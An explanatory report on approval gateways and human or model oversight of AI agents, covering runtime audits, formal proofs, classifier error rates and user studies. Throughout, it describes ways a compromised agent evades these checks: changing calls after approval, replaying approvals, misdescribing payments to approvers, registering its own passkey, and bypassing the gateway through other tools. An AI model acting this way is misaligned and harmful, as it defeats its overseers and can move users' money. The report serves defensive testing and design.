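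One test was whether anyone could change a call after it was approved. A runtime failed if access to its resume function was enough to do this, got a partial mark if only write access to its stored state was enough, and passed if neither was. Edits by the approver did not count against it.

The auditors also tested whether one approval could run an action twice. They repeated approved calls, tried approvals on different calls, and restored an earlier copy of the run state before resuming again.

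They could measure the first property in eight configurations:

| Runtime and feature | Approved call stays unchanged | Approval works only once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK, elicitation | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial |
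| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail, low severity | Pass |

The OpenAI SDK passed because it ties each call's identifier to the call's contents and rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. When a run resumes in LangGraph or Agno, the framework executes the call with whatever arguments are in the saved state, even if someone has changed them since the approval.

All five partial marks in the last column have the same cause. These runtimes normally use each approval only once, but the action ran again after the auditors restored an earlier state. A company could cause the same repeat by accident when it recovers from a backup. Khan's double executions in LangGraph came from two processes resuming at the same moment, so a company needs to test for both causes.

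Software can pass this test even if the approver didn't see the right action. The MCP software passed because the server keeps the arguments. But in a separate test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical approval requests, and both payments ran after the user accepted.

The auditors tested seven configurations for limits on request volume and found none. No runtime appeared to produce a record that a third party could verify. The auditors' counts exclude 32 judgments based on code or documentation, including those about records. The counts also exclude whether the agent could reach its own approval function, because it always can under the auditors' assumptions about the attacker.

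The results can change with each release. An earlier study reported the changed-call fault in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues still found it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. Simply repeating an approved call no longer worked in 3.1.3, but restoring an earlier state still did. A company should repeat its tests after every upgrade.

### What a developer can add

The audit describes the approval features that developers start with, which are only part of a finished system. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can pause before a function runs and return its name and parameters, but according to AWS, the application has to ask the user for approval. Two companies could therefore use the same pause feature and have very different protection.

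*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) compared AZOWL, a framework for assigning and tracking agents' work, with a LangGraph application that had its own approval checks. Each system ran once under each of 14 conditions, for 28 runs in total. All protected writes went to mock services.

The mock inbox received no requests from either system while a report delivery awaited approval, and it received one after approval. In four conditions, the recipient or another approved detail changed before execution, and neither system sent anything. When the delivery address changed, the LangGraph application stopped, while AZOWL asked for approval of the new address under the same task. Hong did not test whether the task could finish after a second approval.

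The comparison also included a crash after the mock service had completed a write but before the agent received the reply. A supervising program withheld the reply, stopped the agent's process and started a new one. Neither system sent a second write. If the service offered a way to look up earlier operations, both systems found the original receipt with one query. Otherwise, both stopped and left the matter for a person to resolve.

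Hong counted requests before the mock service removed duplicates. A later count could miss that a gateway sends every payment twice, because a bank that recognizes repeated idempotency keys would remove the duplicates.

The study ran each condition only once, so it can't show how often either system fails. AZOWL's own approval code made the decisions, but experimental connectors carried out the writes. The runs do show that application code can fill the gap behind LangGraph's failure in the audit.

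### What the formal proof establishes

Tests cover only the sequences someone thought to try. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also analyzed Agent Step-Up with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property. The model allows an unlimited number of sessions. In it, the attacker chooses every tool call, sees every passkey signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send any message to the gateway.

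The proof depends on three assumptions:

1. The person decides from the card's trusted fields, not from the agent's explanation.
2. Enrollment is closed, so the agent can't register the first passkey for someone's account.
3. The approval page is honest and shows the same action that it sends to the passkey for signing.

The main results need different assumptions:

| Proven result | Assumptions needed |
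|---|---|
| Each approval identifier leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| If an action runs, the person's passkey signed its digest for that request | Closed enrollment |
| If an action runs, the person approved that action beforehand | All three |

The last two results cover individually approved actions. A separate result limits the amount and the number of uses for actions under a standing grant.

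Removing any of the assumptions makes an attack possible. Without the first assumption, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the person approves it. The signature covers the actual payment, so an auditor would find it valid even though the person didn't mean to pay 500. If enrollment is open, the agent can register its own passkey and approve its own actions. If the page can't be trusted, the person can read one card while her passkey signs another.

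A company can enforce closed enrollment and protect the server that hosts the page, but it can't guarantee that a person reads the trusted fields.

Tamarin returned the expected result for all 53 statements, including those the researchers expected to be false. However, the proof covers a model of the protocol, and the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python could still contain mistakes. The model also leaves out the free text that a standing grant allows to vary. It leaves out expiry times too, so the proof doesn't establish that the gateway rejects a late approval.

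The researchers also tested the running gateway against scripted attacks and checked a mock ledger for the results. When an approval covered only a run or session, changing the call after approval and reusing the approval both succeeded in every trial. Neither attack succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

### Expiry, races and crashes in ZeroGate

Wang found a fault in expiry handling while testing ZeroGate, the design that uses single-use passes. The gate read the clock before it waited for access to its database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still look valid. If the manager's approval lasted until 16:40, the faulty gate could check the time at 16:39:59, wait two seconds and then pay. Wang changed the gate to read the clock after the wait, then repeated the cloud and fault tests.

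The fault tests covered ten cases, each run once. The gate refused a changed request, an expired pass and an invalid signature. When eight processes presented the same pass, one got through. When eight processes with different passes competed for a shared limit of three, three got through.

In the crash case, the test stopped the process after the gate had marked the pass as used but before the upload. The gate rejected an attempt to reuse the pass, and the test program then completed the upload from the saved request. ZeroGate does not perform this recovery automatically, and Wang did not test recovery after the pass had expired.

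One test run is weak evidence about faults that depend on timing. If two processes caused a double payment in 5% of attempts, a single test would miss the fault 95% of the time, while sixty independent tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

Wang also wrote 73 scenarios and adapted each to payments, email, software deployment and storage. With five repeats, this gave 1,460 inputs, of which the gate should have refused 1,360. ZeroGate's decision code gave the expected answer every time. A check that compared only the action with the approved one wrongly allowed 1,200 inputs, because an action can match even when the policy is outdated or the budget is exhausted. Since the same author wrote the code and the expected answers, the perfect score shows that the code follows the design but doesn't establish that the design covers every danger.

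### Approval in advance or at execution

A system can request approval when an action is ready to run, or earlier, once its details are fixed. Wang compared the two in 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. An automated service approved every write, so the timings don't include the time a person would take to decide.

With approval at execution, a worker process picked up a write, requested a pass and presented the pass to the gate. With approval in advance, the service issued passes for a batch of 160 writes before the first write started. The final step in the table covers the time from when the worker picks up the write until the gate permits it. The total also includes preparation, waiting, the write itself and a check of the result.

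| Workers | Final step, approval at execution | Final step, approval in advance | Mean total, approval at execution | Mean total, approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

The times for the final step are 95th percentiles, so 95% of the writes took no longer than the times given. All 4,800 writes succeeded, and the stored files matched the approved content.

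Early approval shortened the final step but made the whole process longer, mostly because finished passes had to wait for the rest of the batch. Early approval saves time only when the action has to wait anyway. If a payment is due on Friday, the manager can approve it on Thursday without delaying it, but this leaves another day in which the invoice or the policy could change.

### Software time and human time

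Agent Step-Up adds very little delay of its own. On a laptop, Kodathala and colleagues measured a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call and hold it for approval, and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey response. These figures exclude network delay and the time the person takes to respond. Together, they are about one two-millionth of the four hours and five minutes that the invoice waits for the manager.

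In the invoice's approval record, about four hours passed before the manager opened the card, and she then took three minutes to decide. An earlier reminder or a substitute approver might noticeably shorten the process, but faster software would not.

Software speed matters more for calls that run without approval. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) measured at most 0.03 milliseconds of added decision time in an earlier gateway that only allows or denies calls. A company should report software delay separately from the time spent waiting for a human, because an average of the two would not show how long either takes.

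### Acceptance tests for an approval queue

Acceptance tests must cover both the gateway and the routes around it. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes and found that when the built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Wang recommends trying to reach the destination service directly with the agent's real credentials, and shutting down the gate to see whether anything still gets through.

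The tests also need a valid approval that should succeed, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass all the others. For invoice 2291, a company could use this set:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Leave the payment undecided until its deadline | The bank receives no request, and the status becomes "expired" |
| Refuse the payment | The bank receives no request, and the agent gets the reason |
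| Approve 4,800 euros and change nothing | The bank makes one payment of 4,800 euros |
| Change the amount or account after approval | The changed payment does not run without a new approval |
| Resume the approved task from two processes at once, many times | The bank receives one request for each approval |
| Restore an earlier run state after the payment | The bank receives no second request |
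| Let the approval expire while the gateway waits for its database | The bank receives no request |
| Restart all the software before the decision | The same request is still open, with the same details and deadline |
| Stop the process after the bank pays but before it saves the reply | The bank makes no second payment, and the record shows the original result or marks it as unknown |
| Change the policy to forbid the payment after approval | The fresh policy check refuses it |
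| Submit 20 requests in one turn | The manager's queue never exceeds its limit |
| Try to approve, or to register a first passkey, with the agent's credentials | The approval service refuses |
| Stop the gateway and try every other tool the agent has | The bank receives no payment |
| Give the finished record to an outside auditor | The auditor can verify the signature and match it to the executed payment |

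## Measuring decisions and completed work

An approval queue can pass every acceptance test and still be of little use. The manager may approve a forged invoice that the gateway correctly held, or refuse so many valid ones that employees go back to paying suppliers by hand. To find out whether the queue helps, a company has to measure what approvers decide, how long they take and how much work the agents finish.

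### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests decided |
| False refusal rate | Harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests decided |
| Harmful actions executed | Harmful actions that ran ÷ harmful actions the agent proposed |
| Requests per task | Requests sent to approvers ÷ tasks started |
| Time to decision | Time of the decision − time the gateway held the action |
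| Expired requests | Requests without a decision at the deadline ÷ all requests |
| Tasks completed after a pause | Paused tasks completed correctly ÷ all paused tasks |

Someone who hasn't seen the approver's decisions has to establish which requests were harmful. A task counts as completed only if outside records confirm it, such as a bank statement showing one payment of the right amount.

Expired requests need to be reported separately. If a request to pay a forged invoice expires, the company keeps its money, but this doesn't count as a catch because nobody noticed the forgery. Leaving expired requests out of the mean time to decision can also make approvers look faster than they are. If an approver answers 90 requests in ten minutes each and lets ten others expire after six hours, the mean for the decided requests is still ten minutes.

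The share of harmful actions executed depends on the selection policy as well as the approver. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the policy holds and *C* the catch rate. If every held action gets a decision and nothing bypasses the gateway, the share executed is

E = (1 − s) + s(1 − C)

If a policy holds 80% of harmful actions for approval and the approver catches 90% of those, 28% of harmful actions still get through (E = 0.20 + 0.08). A perfect approver would only reduce E to 20%, so this company should improve its selection rules first.

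### What an approval rate leaves out

Many systems already log how often people approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may be true, but the figure alone can't show it. Each of these three approvers gets 1,000 requests and approves 970:

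| Approver | Harmful requests | What she refuses | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | All 30 harmful requests | 100% | 0% |
| Beth | 30 | 30 harmless requests | 0% | 3.1% |
| Carla | 100 | 30 of the harmful requests | 30% | 0% |

If *p* is the share of harmful requests and *F* the false refusal rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [pC + (1 − p)F]

The company knows the left side and none of the three quantities on the right.

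Fatigue is also hard to detect from changes in the approval rate. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and an approver approves every harmless request. She refuses every harmful one in the morning but none in the afternoon. Her approval rate rises from 99% to 100%, which most managers would overlook.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people are more willing to object to a plan, though rejecting a plan may also be a normal way to ask for changes.

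### Simulated approvers

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting harmful requests. Kodathala and colleagues did this in 27,108 scripted trials covering 28 scenario variants and nine approval designs. In each scenario, a fully compromised agent used one technique.

The study centered on Agent Step-Up, the researchers' own design. Five kinds of simulated approver made the decisions, and no people took part. One compared the whole card with the call that the user's task required. Another read only the main fields and missed differences at assumed rates, such as one time in five for a changed name in an email address. A third believed whatever the agent wrote. A fourth was careless, and the fifth became tired.

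A second experiment used 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. Each pair combined an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with a harmful task that an attacker wanted. The test program replayed the benchmark's own solutions to both and inserted the harmful calls just before the last important step of the ordinary task. In the main comparison, the agent claimed to be making the user's call while it requested the attacker's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

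| What the approver saw | Approver compares the request with the task | Approver trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A card built from the call, plus the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The same card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The card stops nearly all of these attacks when the approver compares the request with the task. The remaining 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The card does not help an approver who trusts the agent's text, as long as that text is on the screen.

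The 609 pairs contain only 26 different attacker tasks, so the estimates are less precise than they would be with 609 independent pairs. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.65 for the agent's description and 0.00 to 0.11 for the card. The comparing approver is also better than any person, because it already has the correct call, while a manager has to work out from an employee's request what the payment should be. The result therefore shows that the card contains the information needed to stop the attack, but not how often people would use it.

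More attacks also succeeded with a shorter card. When the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes missed differences, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with a card that showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card.

As in the scripted trials, a second device brought no measurable benefit in the AgentDojo comparisons.

Kodathala and colleagues also ran 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. Agents completed all of them under every design that tied approval to the exact call. They averaged 0.75 approval requests per task, with averages from 0.3 to 1.6 in different parts of the benchmark. At the overall average, an approver who answers 150 requests a day could cover 200 tasks. But the simulated approvers answered immediately, so the results don't show whether an agent finishes a task after waiting four hours for a manager.

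### Fifteen models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also gave the approver's job to 15 language models from nine vendors. They wrote 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that might look suspicious, such as a large payment the user had really asked for. Each model read the user's task with either the agent's description, the card, or the card without the agent's explanation. The models answered four times for every combination, for a total of 6,120 decisions. The test cost $8.48, so having a model check each request is affordable.

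The catch rate rose from 30% with the agent's description to 98% with the card. The worst model caught 13% with the description and 90% with the card. All 15 models approved the weekly report email with the hidden blind copy when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the card.

The description was enough when it repeated the suspicious detail. The models caught 96% of the requests with a lookalike letter in a web address, because the agent's text contained the same false address. With the card, they did worst, at 88%, on visible changes to a value, such as two swapped digits in an account number, because a plausible value can look right even to a careful reader.

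False refusals rose from 0 to 0.16, mostly because the test items had placeholder text such as "<report placeholder>" in place of real messages. This text appeared on the card but not in the description. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 0.02. At 150 harmless requests a day, that would mean three wrong refusals instead of 24. The placeholder doesn't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

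Unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent's text, the models mostly ignored the agent's explanation once they had the card. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The test was small, though, and two-thirds of its requests were harmful, a far higher share than a purchasing manager would normally see.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Model approvers already make decisions in widely used products. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI's Codex offers a comparable setting, Auto-review.

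Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets read-only calls and file edits inside the project folder run without a check. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a call, it reviews the call again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

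The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action, as does a card built from the call. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic published these error rates for the complete classifier:

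| Test set | Number of actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless call blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Harmful action allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Harmful action allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from actions in real work, but it covers only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

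When few calls are harmful, even a classifier with a very low false refusal rate can block more harmless calls than harmful ones. If ten of 10,000 calls are harmful, a classifier with these error rates would block about eight of them and 40 harmless calls. Those mistakes are tolerable in auto mode because the agent can usually try another way, but they would be more annoying if each one stopped a payment to a supplier.

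An outside test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Part of the gap comes from calls that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions that went to the classifier. Anthropic used a different test set, so both figures may be accurate. A company should test a model approver on its own requests before relying on either.

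After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on artificial attack examples from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks.

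### Studies with human participants

In the largest of the studies with human participants, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their decisions show the kind of decline that Kodathala and colleagues had to assume in their fatigue simulation.

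Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it reports no false refusal rates for this experiment. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for all of a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

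*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, and an approval card that shows the exact call may not reveal the problem, because the agent copied the rows in an earlier step.

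Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The researchers divided them equally among four interfaces:

| Interface | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

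As participants got more information, they caught more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. The consequence view directly shows, for example, that an attachment contains raw invoice rows, and links to the steps that support this. Compared with the log, it reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

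The difference between the two studies' catch rates, 13.6% and 75.8%, can't be attributed to a better card alone, because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command. The volunteers only reviewed requests, half of which were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be a bigger problem when violations are rare. Some studies also remind participants to be careful. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people about their privacy concerns beforehand and showed a warning with every permission question, which may have made them more alert than they would be at work.

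Fewer approval requests do not necessarily mean better control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand for whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act in each of four categories, such as spending money.

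| | Decide on every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% compared with deciding on every action, but they also let more unrequested actions through. Blocking was 20.1 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1), which a company would have missed if it measured only requests per task. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

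An unrequested action isn't always harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome one. The simulation also involved no real money or data. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in blocking.

Interviews can help explain why results vary so much between settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, reports that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

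### Does a model approver count as human oversight?

The main argument for counting it is that if people catch one dangerous command in seven and a model catches about six in seven, requiring human review could make users less safe. In auto mode, people also still set the task, can adjust the rules, and decide what to do after repeated blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

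Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot replace the user because only the user knows some of the necessary information. The manager may know that the company is in a dispute with a supplier, although no message mentions it. They also point out that text that misleads an agent could also mislead the model that checks the agent. Auto mode reduces this risk by keeping tool results from the classifier, but it does not address the missing information. When it misjudges whether the user consented, asking the user could settle the question.

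The view that a person's direct answer is more reliable than a model's inference is convincing for a written rule, such as a limit on which folders an agent may read, but less so for a prompt that someone approves without reading.

A model approver can therefore be a better safeguard than a human approver without legally counting as human oversight, and a company should report model and human decisions separately.

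Using both a model and a human reviewer does not automatically combine their strengths. In Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If a person can overrule the model's warning with one click, the final catch rate depends on that person. If a supplier's account number has just changed, the company could require the manager to check the number by phone before the payment continues. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

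### A field trial

None of these studies measured safety, workload and completed work together in a real organization. A company with 40 approvers could measure all three in ten working days. Twenty randomly chosen approvers would see a card with the agent's description, and the other 20 would see a card built from the call. The company would keep the selection policy, deadlines and reminders the same for both groups.

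One request in 100 would be a harmless test that looks like a real error, such as a known supplier's invoice with a different account number. The gateway would cancel every test payment whatever the approver decided. The company should tell approvers beforehand that there will be tests, but not when, and promise not to use the results to judge individuals. Some tests should begin before the policy check, because tests placed directly in the queue can't show which errors the policy would let through.

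With 150 requests a day, each group would decide on 30,000 requests, including 300 tests. If the true catch rates were 50% and 70%, about 93 independent tests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Tests answered by the same person are not independent. With 15 tests per person and a correlation of 0.1 between that person's answers, 300 tests provide about as much information as 125 independent tests (300/(1 + 14 × 0.1)), which is still more than the 93 needed.

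| Question | What the company would measure |
|---|---|
| Is it safer? | Catch rate on the tests, and the share of all test payments that would have run |
| Does it block good work? | False refusal rate, based on a second review of refused requests and a random sample of approved ones |
| How much work is it? | Requests per task, reading time, time to decision and expired requests |
| Do the agents finish? | Tasks completed correctly after a pause, according to bank and delivery records |

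The second reviewer should not know what the first approver decided. The company should also place the tests at random points in the day. Careless people reaching more prompts may explain part of Anthropic's result, but with random placement it could not explain a fall in the catch rate in the afternoon.

A company should count completed tasks separately for short waits, waits of several hours and overnight waits. If agents finish 95% of tasks after a ten-minute wait but only 70% after an overnight wait, the company has a problem with saved run states or outdated information, and faster approvals would hide it without fixing it. If an employee loses patience with the agent and makes a payment by hand, that task should count as unfinished.

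Before the trial starts, the company must decide how much lost work it would accept for better protection. It might adopt the new card only if the catch rate rises and the data rule out a fall of more than two percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Yan set no such limit in advance and so could not claim that the three designs completed required work equally well. Hossain and colleagues could not rule out a loss of more than five points in legitimate approvals. With 20 people per group, the company's estimate might also be too imprecise, in which case it would have to extend the trial before replacing the old card.
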